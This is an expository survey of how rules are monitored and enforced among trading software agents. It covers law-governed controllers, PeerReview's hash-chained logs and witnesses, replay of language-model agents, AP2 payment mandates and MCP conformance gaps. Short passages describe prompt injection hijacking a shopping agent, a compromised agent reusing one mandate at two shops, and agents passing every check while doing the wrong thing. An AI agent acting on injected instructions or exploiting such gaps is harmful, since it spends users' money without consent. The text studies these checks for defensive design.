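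In one run of an auction, a buyer called BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at €18. The specification forbids this, so the scene manager rejected the bid and BIGWire's governor notified it of the rejection. The other traders did not have to deal with a meaningless bid and needed no code to recognise one.

Because the scene manager has a record of everything the agents have said in the scene, constraints can depend on earlier messages. For example, the designer can specify that once a round of bids and offers is over, buyers may accept only the lowest offer.

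### Controllers that share a law

A scene manager handles every message in its scene. Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, object to central coordinators of this kind because they become bottlenecks and bring everything to a halt when they fail. In their design, a group of agents adopts a common set of rules, called a law, and each agent sends its messages through a controller that has a copy of the law. The controller also records information about its agent, such as its remaining budget, and the agent cannot change this record. The controller decides what to do with each message based only on the message, the record and the law.

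To make sure that two controllers are following the same law, the sender's controller attaches to each message a hash, a short code computed from the text of the law. The recipient's controller accepts the message only if the hash matches the hash of its own copy of the law.

Minsky and Ungureanu's main example protects a database from overuse. Each client has a budget, each query uses one unit, and the controller forwards a query only if the client has a unit left. A similar law could govern bids by deducting each bid from the bidder's budget and refunding it if the bid loses. Suppose B1 has a budget of 40 and bids 50. No rule in the law covers a bid above the budget, so the controller neither forwards the bid nor changes B1's budget. B1 gets no notice and may think the network lost its bid. The law's designer can prevent this by adding a rule that sends the bidder an explanation, as one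 version of the database law does when a transfer of budget fails.

Enforcing this law requires information only about B1. A law that every bid must beat the previous one is harder to enforce, because B1's controller has no access to B2's bids. The auctioneer's controller receives every bid, so it could check each one on arrival. Minsky and Ungureanu show that their controllers can enforce any policy that a central coordinator can, if necessary by sending every message through one agent. But routing every message through one agent brings back the bottleneck, so the design works best for rules that concern one agent at a time.

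### What a filter can enforce

Blocking messages stops agents from saying things they shouldn't, but it doesn't help when an agent takes delivery of a book and then fails to respond. Minsky and Ungureanu handle such cases by giving controllers a timer. In another version of the database law, if a client makes no query for 10 seconds, its controller sets its unused budget to zero and returns the units to the agent that hands them out. This works even if the client doesn't cooperate or is no longer running.

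A market could collect debts in the same way if its members deposited money with it. When the bookseller's delivery message arrived, the law firm's controller could start a timer, and after 24 hours it could transfer the $12 itself. This goes further than the checks in the earlier sections because it makes the payment happen. But it works only for things that exist as entries in the controllers' records, so a controller can't mail a book or find out whether the parcel that arrived was empty.

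Esteva and colleagues' governors also track obligations, which the specification defines as duties to send a particular message in a particular scene. When a buyer accepts an offer, its governor adds the payment to a list of obligations, and removes it once the buyer sends the required message. Unless that message itself moves the money, the governor is recording only that the buyer has announced a payment.

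The gap is smaller for digital goods, because delivering them means sending a message. In NetBill, a payment scheme that Alberti used as a test case, the seller first sends the goods encrypted and supplies the key after payment. Alberti counts the customer as having received the goods once both messages have arrived. A monitor can check that they arrived in the right order, but it would have to decrypt and examine the file to find out whether it was the one the customer ordered.

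A fraud can take place without anyone breaking the protocol's rules. The Needham-Schroeder protocol lets two parties prove their identities by exchanging encrypted random numbers that only the right party can read. Gavin Lowe discovered an attack on it eighteen years after its publication. Suppose a customer starts a conversation with a dishonest shop. The shop uses what she sends to start a second conversation, with her bank, and gets her to decrypt the bank's reply for it, so the bank concludes that it is talking to her. Alberti rediscovered this attack with a version of the SOCS-SI software that generates records instead of checking them. He asked for a record that obeyed every rule but left one party wrong about whom it was talking to, and the program produced the attack, which consists of six messages. A monitor that saw all six would have reported that everyone had complied.

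### Delay and trust

A monitor works from copies, so it need not slow down the agents, although it may report a violation after the goods have gone. A filter delays every message. Minsky and Ungureanu estimated the delay for a message that would normally take 100 milliseconds to cross the internet, on the assumption that a controller needs 1 millisecond to apply the law and a central coordinator 2:

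| Arrangement | Added delay | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| a controller on each agent's own machine | about 2 ms | 2% |
| one central coordinator | about 100 ms | 100% |
| a separate remote controller for each agent | about 200 ms | 200% |

Their actual controllers were slower, taking about 3.5 milliseconds per event, which would raise the first figure to about 7%. In tests on a 296 MHz machine, one controller processed 290 to 390 events a second. Esteva and colleagues give no timings for AMELI, but a bid there makes four hops instead of one.

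Running the law firm's controller on the firm's own computer adds the least delay, but it also gives strangers the least assurance because the firm may be able to alter the controller. Others could not detect this from the hash, since an altered controller could attach the correct hash and then ignore the law. Minsky and Ungureanu accept local controllers as protection against accidental violations, such as bugs. They recommend controllers that a trusted authority runs or certifies, with signed messages between controllers, to protect against deliberate violations. Most of the delay in an open system would therefore come from using a controller that the other side can trust, and very little from checking the rules.

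The authority would also have considerable power, because a law can rewrite a message in transit or deliver it under another sender's name. Minsky and Ungureanu regard both as useful features. Agents that join such a group have to trust that the law is fair and that the controllers apply it. A dishonest monitor can do less damage, since it can falsely accuse an agent but can't stop or change a sale. The accused agent can contest the report if it has its own records that others will accept.

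Privacy is a problem for both designs. To enforce a rule about prices, a scene manager has to read the prices, so whoever runs the market learns what every trader bid. A controller on the bidder's own machine would not reveal the bid to an outside operator. Agents can encrypt their messages to hide the content from a monitor, but then the monitor can check only who wrote to whom and when.

### Lost flexibility and outside dealing

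In Chopra and Singh's example, a customer sends a harmless reminder that the protocol does not mention. SOCS-SI would not flag the reminder, because it allows any event that no rule forbids. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) reports the argument that expectations leave agents more freedom than state machines do, for this sort of reason. AMELI would reject the reminder because the protocol has no such message at that point. A controller would ignore it unless the law had a rule for it.

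The permissive approach can still catch serious problems. Their other customer, who withholds payment until the merchant answers a question about the warranty, would still violate the payment rule in SOCS-SI when the deadline passed. A designer can also limit the harm from filtering by writing few rules. Minsky and Ungureanu recommend putting only what is critical to the group into the law and leaving everything else to the agents.

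None of these systems can govern messages that agents send by another route. The law firm and the bookseller might meet in a market and then finish their deal by email, perhaps to avoid a fee. A monitor that saw the delivery but not the payment would wrongly report that the firm had not paid. Bidders could also agree by email to keep their bids low, and each bid would still pass every check.

Minsky and Ungureanu say that joining a group is voluntary and that the law applies only to messages sent under it. To get agents to join, they attach the law to something agents want. If a database accepts only queries that come through a controller with the right law, every client has to use one. An auction house can require the same for bids, because it decides which bids to accept. But a bookseller with many competitors may lose customers to shops that don't ask them to install anything.

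## PeerReview and signed mandates: evidence when participants may lie

Suppose the bookseller delivers the $12 book and later complains that nobody has paid for it. The law firm's agent says it sent the payment message on Tuesday, and the bookseller's agent denies receiving it. Each produces a message record that supports its own account. Venkatraman and Singh's test cannot settle the dispute, because it assumes that agents timestamp messages honestly and that the network loses none. The two agents dealt with each other directly, so no third party has a copy of the message.

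### What a signature settles

A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer uses a private key that only it should hold, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. An agent that has signed a message cannot credibly deny it later, unless someone stole the key. Security engineers call this property non-repudiation. It settles less of the dispute than the firm might hope:

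| Claim | Does a signature settle it? |
|---|---|
| The firm accepted the offer at $12 | Yes, if the firm signed the acceptance |
| The firm sent the payment message on Tuesday | No, because it could have signed the message today and written Tuesday's date on it |
| The bookseller received the message | Only if the bookseller signed a receipt |
| The bookseller has produced all its messages | No |
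| The money reached the bookseller's account | No, unless someone who can see the account signs a statement |

A receipt would help the firm most, but the bookseller can refuse to send one. Without one, the firm cannot show whether the bookseller is lying or the network lost the message.

### Logs that expose a deletion

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed a system for networks whose computers belong to parties that may not trust each other. Each computer, or node, keeps a log of everything it sends and receives. An entry has a sequence number s, a type t (such as "send" or "receive") and some content c. The node also computes a hash for each entry:

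hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

H is a hash function that turns data into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find other data that gives the same code. The symbol ‖ means joining pieces end to end. Each hash takes the previous one as input, so it depends on every earlier entry in the log.

Under PeerReview, the firm's payment message would travel like this:

1. The firm's agent logs the message and computes the new hash.
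2. It sends the message with the previous hash, the sequence number, and a signature on the sequence number and the new hash. Haeberlen and colleagues call this signed pair an authenticator.
3. The bookseller's agent recomputes the hash from what it received, and discards the message if the signature does not fit.
4. Otherwise it logs the receipt and returns an acknowledgement, which contains an authenticator for its own new entry.

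The acknowledgement commits the bookseller to having logged the payment message and to everything before it in the log. Neither side can fake receiving a message, because the log entry for a received message must include the sender's authenticator.

A toy hash shows what happens if the bookseller later deletes the entry. In this example, each entry's contents are a number and the starting hash is 5. Multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the entry's number and keeping the last two digits gives the new hash.

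| Entry | Event in the bookseller's log | Number | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sends an offer to the firm | 12 | 7 × 5 + 12 = 47 |
| 2 | receives the firm's payment message | 45 | 7 × 47 + 45 = 374, so 74 |
| 3 | sends an offer to another customer | 30 | 7 × 74 + 30 = 548, so 48 |

The bookseller has signed all three hashes. The firm holds the signed 47 and 74, and the other customer holds the signed 48. If the bookseller removes entry 2, entry 3 comes directly after entry 1, and its hash becomes 59, the last two digits of 7 × 47 + 30 = 359. This doesn't match the signed 48, so anyone who has both the shortened log and that signed hash can prove that the bookseller tampered with the log. The missing entry number wouldn't be proof by itself, because PeerReview allows gaps in the numbering.

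With the toy hash, the bookseller could cheat by changing entry 3's number from 30 to 19, which brings the hash back to 48, but it could not find such a replacement with a real hash function. It could also remove entries 2 and 3, but then it would have no entries to match the two later hashes it had signed.

### Witnesses

A craftier bookseller would keep two logs, one with the payment to show the firm and one without it to show everyone else. Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a node that has 10 units of storage to lend. If it grants 8 units to one client and 5 to another at the same time, each client sees a reply that is valid on its own. B1 faced a similar problem in the fish market, where only the auctioneer had heard both bidders.

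PeerReview therefore gives every node a set of witnesses, other nodes that check on it. Any node that receives an authenticator forwards it to the signer's witnesses. From time to time, a witness takes the earliest and latest authenticators it has and demands all the log entries in between. Only a node with a single log can produce one chain that contains every hash it signed, so if a node keeps two logs, its own signatures prove that it did.

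Witnesses also deal with the missing receipt. If the bookseller does not acknowledge the payment message, the firm sends the message to the bookseller's witnesses, who forward it to the bookseller. Until the bookseller acknowledges it, honest nodes treat the bookseller as suspected and can refuse to deal with it. If the network really did lose the first copy, the bookseller can acknowledge this one and end the suspicion. This seems sensible because nobody has to establish whether the first copy arrived.

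The witnesses then check whether the node behaved properly. Each witness has a reference implementation, a copy of the program that the node is supposed to run. The witness loads a saved state from the log into this copy, feeds in the logged inputs and compares the outputs with the logged ones. A difference proves that the node departed from the program, and any other node can repeat the test. The program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write the rules in a formal notation.

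### What PeerReview guarantees

PeerReview can report two things about a node. "Exposed" means that there is proof of misbehaviour, and "suspected" means that the node has left a message or a demand for its log unanswered. A correct node is one that follows the protocol. Haeberlen and colleagues prove that:

- If a node never acknowledges a message from a correct node, every correct node eventually suspects it and goes on suspecting it.
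- If a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, directly or through a chain of messages, every correct node eventually exposes, or suspects forever, at least one faulty node involved in that chain.
- No correct node ever exposes another correct node, or suspects one forever.

The second guarantee is limited to "at least one faulty node" because a culprit may have accomplices who withhold what they saw. If the bookseller cheats only a dishonest warehouse, and the warehouse doesn't report it, the firm may be able to catch only the warehouse.

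The proof depends on six assumptions. Nodes behave deterministically, so the same inputs always give the same outputs. Messages between correct nodes arrive if the sender retries often enough. The hash function is secure. Each node has one key pair tied to one identity, and nobody can forge its signatures. Every witness has the reference implementation. For every node, either the node or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

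The assumption about identity is hard to meet in an open system, because a bookseller that can get a new key in a minute can return under a new name after being exposed.

PeerReview also cannot check whether a node reports the outside world truthfully. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The bookseller's bank balance is also a fact about the outside world, so the logs can prove that the payment message arrived but not that the $12 reached the account.

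### What it costs

Haeberlen and colleagues added PeerReview to a network filesystem, a peer-to-peer email service and a system that streams video by having viewers pass it on to each other. In the email service, three nodes conspired to censor a stored message by claiming that it did not exist, and PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply. They measured these costs:

| Application | Measure | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
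|---|---|---|---|
| filesystem | round trip for an empty request | 0.078 ms | 1.624 ms |
| filesystem, 2 witnesses per server | requests each server can handle | full rate | about a third |
| email, 5 witnesses per node | traffic each node sends | 18.0 kbit/s | 80.5 kbit/s |

Creating and checking signatures causes most of the delay. An extra 1.5 milliseconds is large for computers in the same room but would hardly affect a purchase over the internet. The filesystem's capacity falls to a third because each server also has to replay the work of two others, although servers can postpone this replay until a quiet period. Each email node's log grew by 14.4 MB an hour, or less than 125 GB a year.

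The number of witnesses limits how large the system can get. If up to 10% of nodes may be faulty, a system of 10,000 nodes needs 1,000 witnesses per node to guarantee that every node has an honest one. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore also offer a version that accepts a small risk. If a fraction φ of the N nodes is faulty and each node has ψ witnesses picked at random, the chance that all of one node's witnesses are faulty is about φ^ψ. The chance that this happens to at least one node is 1 − (1 − φ^ψ)^N. With φ at 10% and N at 10,000, ten witnesses per node keep that chance to about one in a million.

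The PeerReview paper estimated that, on the home broadband of 2007, the email service could grow to about 130 nodes with the strict guarantee and to more than 10,000 with the relaxed one. The relaxed version needs a believable limit on the share of faulty nodes, which nobody can vouch for if one company can register a thousand agents overnight.

### Agents without a reference program

Replay suits a file server because a request for a file has only one right answer. A bookseller may ask $12 or $13 for the same book without breaking any rule. If a witness replayed the bookseller's log through another bookseller's program, the outputs would routinely differ, and PeerReview would expose an agent that had done nothing wrong. The bookseller could instead deposit its own program as the reference. The audit would then show only that it ran the deposited program, which might itself cheat customers,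 and the witnesses would learn its pricing policy. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend leaving anything sensitive out of the part that witnesses can check, but most of a trading agent's program may be sensitive.

Language models add a second difficulty, because they are hard to replay exactly. PeerReview can handle ordinary randomness by saving the random seed, and clocks by logging the time of each event. But a model on a shared server can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting at which it always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and *DiFR* (2025) explains that the batch's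 size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that point may change too. Other users' activity could therefore, in principle, affect whether the firm's agent accepts an offer.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for finding out which step made an agent fail, deals with this by recording the model's output as if it were an input and re-running the ordinary code around the model. This works well for debugging, but a witness cannot use the replay to check the decision not to pay, because that decision is now a recorded input, like the weather station's wind speed.

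For agents from different parties, it is probably better to keep the logs but drop the replay. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest this for systems with formal rules, where auditors could check the secure logs directly against the rules. The rules could be commitments with deadlines, like those SOCS-SI checks. The firm could then run any program it liked, and a witness would need only the rule that a delivery on Monday requires a payment by Tuesday. This would remove the need for a reference program, a deterministic model and access to the firm's private policy, but checking deadlines would require trustworthy times.

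### Proving which model ran

Since 2025, researchers have made models much easier to replay. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits the AI company Thinking Machines Lab with showing, in September 2025, that outputs varied between runs mainly because the batch size changed. Doing the additions in an order that does not depend on the batch fixes this. On fixed hardware and software, a verifier can then run the model once and check that the results are identical.

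Computing every token in a fixed order slows the server down, so *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens at normal speed, replays them in a fixed order, and corrects any that differ. A server can limit the replay to requests that need it. *EigenAI* (2026) settles disputes by exact replay, in which independent parties re-run the model on the same input and compare the outputs. Even one bit of variation between honest runs would ruin this method, because nobody could tell it from cheating.

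Replay can also check training. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), an auditor checks a company that customers have paid to fine-tune a model (train it further) on their data. The auditor repeats some of the training steps and compares the results with sealed records. In the main tests, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 steps matched bit for bit. The method raised no false alarms in 15,000 checks of clean records.

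Exact matching is harder when the two sides use different chips or software, so some tests accept approximate matches. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes that agents commit to a stated level of reproducibility. Its code-writing agents reproduced their output perfectly. For prose-writing agents, it lowers the required similarity between the original and the replay to 0.10 to allow for paraphrase. It reports an average similarity of 0.114 between models from different providers. The paper describes this average as well below the threshold, but it is actually above it, so by these figures an average answer from the wrong model would pass.

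Hardware attestation is another way to show what software ran. A processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The verifier does not need to repeat the work but has to trust the manufacturer. Haeberlen and colleagues did not use this approach because it requires special hardware, a trusted operating system kernel and a way to certify both. It has since become more practical, and EigenAI's design includes a protected area of the processor that gets its keys from a key management service.

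At best, each of these methods can show that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. Suppose the firm proves that an unmodified, well-regarded model wrote every message its agent sent. The firm may still have told the model to "take delivery and never pay", and the model may have followed that instruction. Even if the firm reveals its instructions, the bookseller still has to judge whether the agent's behaviour kept to the protocol. For that it needs the protocol and the message record, which it could have used without knowing the model.

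Attestation is more useful for small programs with predictable behaviour. The bookseller could use it to confirm that the firm was running an unaltered copy of Minsky and Ungureanu's controller, which it cannot confirm from the hash of the law. This would give the bookseller some evidence about the agent's conduct, because a genuine controller will not forward a forbidden message, whatever the model behind it outputs.

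### Mandates for agent payments

Payment companies mostly ask a different question, whether the user authorised the agent's actions. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide evidence of that authorisation. In April 2026, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry association that sets authentication standards, as a starting point for the association's own standards. The company released version 0.2 at the same time, adding support for payments that agents make while the user is away.

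AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that it is infeasible to prevent prompt injection, in which instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a product description, take control of the agent. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary deterministic code to do all the checking, even for a merchant that uses a language model to talk to customers.

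The evidence consists mainly of mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate applies to one particular purchase. The documentation includes a worked example with a pair of sneakers:

1. The agent drafts open mandates for one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in women's size 9, from a named merchant, for at most $200, within the next hour.
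2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows the mandates to the user. When the user approves, for example with a fingerprint, it signs them. They name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the merchant signs the checkout, which lists the item and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this purchase. Both contain the hash of the merchant's checkout, so nobody can move the payment to a different order.
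5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the checkout mandates and passes the token to its payment processor, which checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. The merchant and the processor each sign a receipt.

If the user is present, there are no open mandates, and the user approves the closed ones on the trusted surface. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the signing and checking as follows:

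| Document | Who signs | Who checks it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | merchant | merchant, against the mandate | what the merchant offered, and at what price |
| Checkout mandate | user, or agent within the user's limits | merchant | the agent could buy these items |
| Payment mandate | user, or agent within the user's limits | credential provider, card network, payment processor | the agent could pay this amount to this merchant |
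| Checkout receipt | merchant | shopping agent | the merchant accepted or refused the order |
| Payment receipt | payment processor | shopping agent, credential provider, card network | the processor accepted or refused the payment |

The payment receipt would have helped the law firm, because a bookseller that denied being paid would have to contradict a statement signed by its own payment processor, which is in a much better position than either agent to know whether the payment was made. The bookseller would also have had less reason to worry, because it would start the payment before sending the book. The firm would then bear the risk that no book arrives, and AP2 does not cover delivery. Stone (2026) proposes combining AP2 with another protocol that would handle proof of delivery, escrow and missed deadlines.

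The Universal Commerce Protocol forbids a merchant to complete an order without a checkout mandate when the merchant and the shopping platform both support AP2 within the protocol. This is regimentation again, but each merchant blocks orders itself, so no central filter is needed.

### What the mandates leave open

The signature recording a user's approval may come from the company that provides the agent. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two arrangements. In one, the user signs with a credential from an issuer the merchant trusts, such as a bank. In the other, the agent's provider shows the mandate to the user and then signs it with its own key. The second is simpler to set up, but the merchant has to rely on the provider's claim that the user agreed. If the agent buys something the user did not want, the provider may have an interest in showing that the user approved.

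A merchant also cannot tell whether the agent is using the same open mandate somewhere else. Suppose the user allows the agent to buy one pair of sneakers from either of two shops, and an attacker takes control of the agent. The agent could then present the mandate to both shops, and each would see a valid authorisation. AP2 forbids the agent to use the mandate again unless the first shop has signed a refusal, but a compromised agent may ignore this rule. AP2 suggests guarding the agent's signing key with ordinary code. The credential provider and the card network may refuse the second payment if they notice the overlap, but the specification does not require them to.

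Even a signed number can be ambiguous. The documentation defines the limit on a payment's amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. A checker that followed the example and read the limit in dollars would treat a limit of 1,500 cents ($15) as $1,500.

The evidence is also incomplete because AP2 requires receipts but has no hash-chained logs or witnesses. If a party loses or hides a document, this may therefore go undetected unless someone else has a copy. The specification explains how to check that the mandates and receipts in a dispute belong together, but does not say how long anyone must keep them, how to obtain them from an unwilling party, or who should win the dispute.

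Most of these gaps look fixable, but an agent that misunderstands its user is harder to deal with. Suppose a lawyer asks for "the new edition of the contracts handbook", and the agent drafts a mandate for last year's edition. The trusted surface displays the title, and the lawyer approves it without looking closely. Every signature is valid, the price is within the limit, and the bookseller delivers exactly what the mandate describes. The evidence shows that the lawyer approved the wrong book. The AP2 specification does not cover how an agent works out what its user wants.

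A mandate can also omit part of the user's request. In one of the documentation's examples, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Version 0.2 has standard limits for merchants, items, amounts, payment methods and dates, but none for closeness to a stage. Unless the mandate lists the acceptable seats one by one, the agent could spend $1,000 on seats at the back and pass every check. Developers can add new kinds of limit, but someone must first define "close" in a way that a program can test. A merchant that does not recognise a new limit must treat the check as failed, which can bring the user back to confirm.

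AP2's mandates are better described as proof that the user approved a text than as proof of the user's intent, which is how AP2 presents them. They also limit the damage if the text was wrong. A user who can lose at most $200 to an agent's mistake is much better off than one whose agent holds an unrestricted card, and a merchant that can prove it followed the mandate has a good answer to a complaint.

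Banks may not see all of this evidence yet. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that merchants, card issuers and card networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents that would give these parties a way to obtain that information.

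### Limits that pass from agent to agent

AP2's current version does not cover a shopping agent handing part of its task to another agent. In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose writing the limits into the agents' own credentials. Their scheme has four stages, beginning with the agent's developer and the company that operates it and ending with the running agent. A list of permitted actions is signed at each stage, and each later list may include only actions from the one before it.

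For example, the developer of a purchasing agent might allow it to search, buy and issue refunds. The law firm operating the agent allows only searching and buying. When the firm's agent asks a specialist agent to compare prices, it passes on only permission to search. If the specialist then tries to buy a book, the bookseller can see from the signatures that it isn't allowed to. A mistake in the settings further down the chain cannot restore the permission, because it does not change what the earlier parties signed. Zou and colleagues contrast this with systems that decide on permissions while the agents are running, where one bad policy file can widen an agent's powers without anyone noticing.

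The two designs set limits at different levels of detail. An AP2 mandate can specify one pair of sneakers for at most $200, while InterSAGE's credentials describe which kinds of action an agent may take. A merchant could reasonably want both, using the credential to decide whether to deal with the agent and the mandate to decide whether to accept a particular order.

InterSAGE also has agents record their actions in a signed hash chain, so that they cannot later deny a transfer of money. Unlike PeerReview, it relies on a trusted kernel, the core of the operating system, to protect the key and make the record. This avoids the traffic that witnesses generate. But the firm owns the computer its agent runs on, and if it can tamper with the kernel, it can sign two different histories, as the dishonest bookseller could. To guard against this, a customer would need either attestation of the kernel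 or witnesses. Zou and colleagues describe their work as a positioning paper and leave detailed proofs and performance tests to later publications, so it is too early to say how well the design would work.

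## The Model Context Protocol: what conformance tests find and miss

Unlike FIPA's language, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has become a common way for companies' programs to interact. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. MCP has a machine-readable message format, hundreds of written rules and an official test suite, but MCP software still doesn't implement many of the rules.

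### Hosts, clients and servers

Suppose a lawyer orders a book through an AI assistant. The assistant application is the host. For each outside service, the host creates a client, a component that exchanges messages with that service. The bookseller runs an MCP server, which offers tools such as "search catalogue" and "place order". An order goes like this:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
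2. The host shows the list to its language model, which picks "place order" and fills in the title and address.
3. The client sends the call to the server.
4. The server does the work and returns a result, which the host can add to the text the model is reading.

A server can also request text from the host's model, which is called "sampling", or a confirmation or missing detail from the user, which is called "elicitation". Many servers are ordinary programs rather than agents, but strangers run them, so the host still has to work with software it can't inspect.

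Most developers leave message handling to an official library, or SDK (software development kit), which turns each incoming message into a data object, checks it and passes it to the developer's code. By July 2026 developers and their build systems were downloading the four main libraries close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard. If a library does not check a rule, neither does any program built on it, unless the developer adds a check.

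### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

MCP's specification has two parts. A schema defines the format of each message, including its fields and their permitted values. Prose documents set out rules for behaviour, using capitalised keywords to show how binding each rule is. The keyword definitions come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body.

| Keyword | Meaning | Example from MCP |
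|---|---|---|
| MUST | an absolute requirement | a server must let clients ask which versions and features it supports |
| SHOULD | a developer may ignore the rule for a good reason, after weighing the consequences | a server that has said it will announce changes to its tools should send a notice when they change |
| MAY | truly optional | a client may ask about the server's features before doing anything else |

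*RFC Key Words* (Bradner, 1997), which defines MAY for the IETF, requires software without an optional feature to be ready to work with software that has it, perhaps with fewer functions.

Rules that use SHOULD raise a milder form of the problem with FIPA's definitions. If the bookseller's server changes its tools without sending a notice, its developer may have weighed the consequences of omitting it or simply forgotten. The messages are the same in both cases, so a test can show that the notice is missing but not that anyone broke the rule.

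### The official conformance suite

The Model Context Protocol's test suite checks programs from the outside. According to the project's *MCP Conformance Test Framework*, the suite tests a server by connecting as a client, sending requests and checking the replies. It tests a client by starting its own server, running the client against that server and checking the messages they exchange. Anyone can run the suite, including developers who don't use an official library.

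The project also uses the suite to grade its libraries. Under Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, a library must pass every applicable required test to be in the top tier and 80% of them to be in the second. Tests for experimental features and tests whose correctness has been disputed don't count.

The pass rate covers only existing tests, so a library can score 100% and still fail to implement a rule that has no test. In a proposal on conformance tests, the project said that tests arrived late or never, and sometimes revealed that two supposedly compliant libraries behaved differently. Under the policy it adopted in 2026, a change to observable behaviour cannot become final until the suite has a test for it. A file must list each MUST and SHOULD in the change, with either a test or a reason for not having one. Failing a test for a SHOULD produces only a warning. The policy does not apply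 to changes finalised before it was adopted, so older rules may still have no test.

### Comparing the schema with the code

In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead checked the code of the libraries themselves, comparing version 1.26.0 of the Python library and version 1.29.0 of the TypeScript library with the specification of 25 November 2025.

Their program checks the specification's schema with ordinary code, which lists the constraints on each field, finds the same field in the library and compares the two. For the specification's prose, the program collects 485 sentences containing the capitalised keywords. It searches the library for functions related to each rule, then asks a language model, GPT-5.5, three times whether the code omits a necessary check. If most of the answers are yes, the rule becomes a candidate.

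The program then tries to confirm each candidate. For example, it gives the library an invalid value and checks whether the library accepts it. For a rule about behaviour, it rereads the surrounding code and, where it can, runs a short conversation that breaks the rule.

One gap that it confirmed concerns sampling. When a server asks the host's model to write something, it can include a number called costPriority, which expresses how much it cares about using a cheap model. The check went as follows:

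1. The schema limits costPriority to between 0 and 1.
2. The Python library defines the field as an optional decimal number, with no minimum or maximum.
3. The two do not match, so the program records a candidate.
4. The program creates a set of preferences with a costPriority of 1001, and the Python library accepts it.

The TypeScript library enforces the limits.

What happens next depends on the host. Suppose a host scores each model by multiplying costPriority by the model's cheapness, multiplying a similar number called intelligencePriority by the model's ability, and adding the results. A cheap model has cheapness 0.9 and ability 0.3, and a strong model has 0.2 and 0.9. With intelligencePriority at 0.9, the scores are:

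| costPriority | Cheap model | Strong model | Host's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.91 | strong |
| 1001 | 901.17 | 201.01 | cheap |

The invalid value outweighs everything else. This is more likely to harm an honest server with a bug, which would get the wrong model and no error message, than to help a dishonest one. A dishonest server could get the cheap model within the rules by sending 1 for cost and 0 for intelligence. The host can also ignore the numbers, since the Model Context Protocol's *ModelPreferences* page for the C# library describes them as advisory.

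Sun and colleagues confirmed 13 gaps in the Python library and 19 in the TypeScript one:

| Missing check | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| a required field is present | 1 | 2 |
| a number is within its limits | 3 | 0 |
| a web address or similar identifier is well formed | 3 | 12 |
| a template for such identifiers is well formed | 2 | 2 |
| encoded data is valid | 2 | 0 |
| a rule about behaviour | 2 | 3 |
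| Total | 13 | 19 |

Seven of the gaps occur in both libraries, so there are 25 different ones. The libraries' developers reproduced and confirmed them.

The language model was not reliable on its own. Only 5 of the 39 candidates from the prose rules survived the final step, compared with 27 of the 44 from the schema. In one false alarm, the model flagged a function for not checking whether the opening handshake was complete, but another layer of the library had already rejected the early request. The program found related code for only about 70% of the prose rules, so there may be more gaps it could not detect.

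### Why the official suite passed both libraries

The same versions of each library passed all 42 applicable checks in the official suite and all the required checks in a suite from another developer, Yaw Labs. Neither suite exposed any of the gaps.

Sun and colleagues explain that both suites mostly send valid messages, so they rarely show how a library handles invalid ones. A tester's own client may also reject a bad value before sending it. These runs also tested only servers, and because costPriority travels from a server to a client, they could not have exposed that gap.

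This seems mostly a limit of the tests that existed rather than of testing from outside. The official suite can test clients, so someone could write a test in which the suite's server sends a costPriority of 1001 and waits for an error.

It is less clear that a client should return one. A schema defines a valid message, but it doesn't by itself specify what the recipient of an invalid message must do. A client that accepts 1001 from a server may therefore be compliant, even though the server has broken the format. Sun and colleagues count a gap wherever a library fails to enforce a constraint. That definition is useful to library maintainers, but it means that some of the 13 gaps may not be violations.

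### Thirty-two public servers

Sun and colleagues also tested 32 public servers written in TypeScript, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Adobe. They sent malformed values for two fields in the handshake, the addresses of the client's website and icon. All 32 servers that completed the handshake accepted both malformed values.

The researchers conclude that gaps in the library spread to the programs built on it. They are probably right, but a server that used no official library and ignored the two fields would produce the same result. For example, a server that never displays a client's icon has little reason to check the icon's address.

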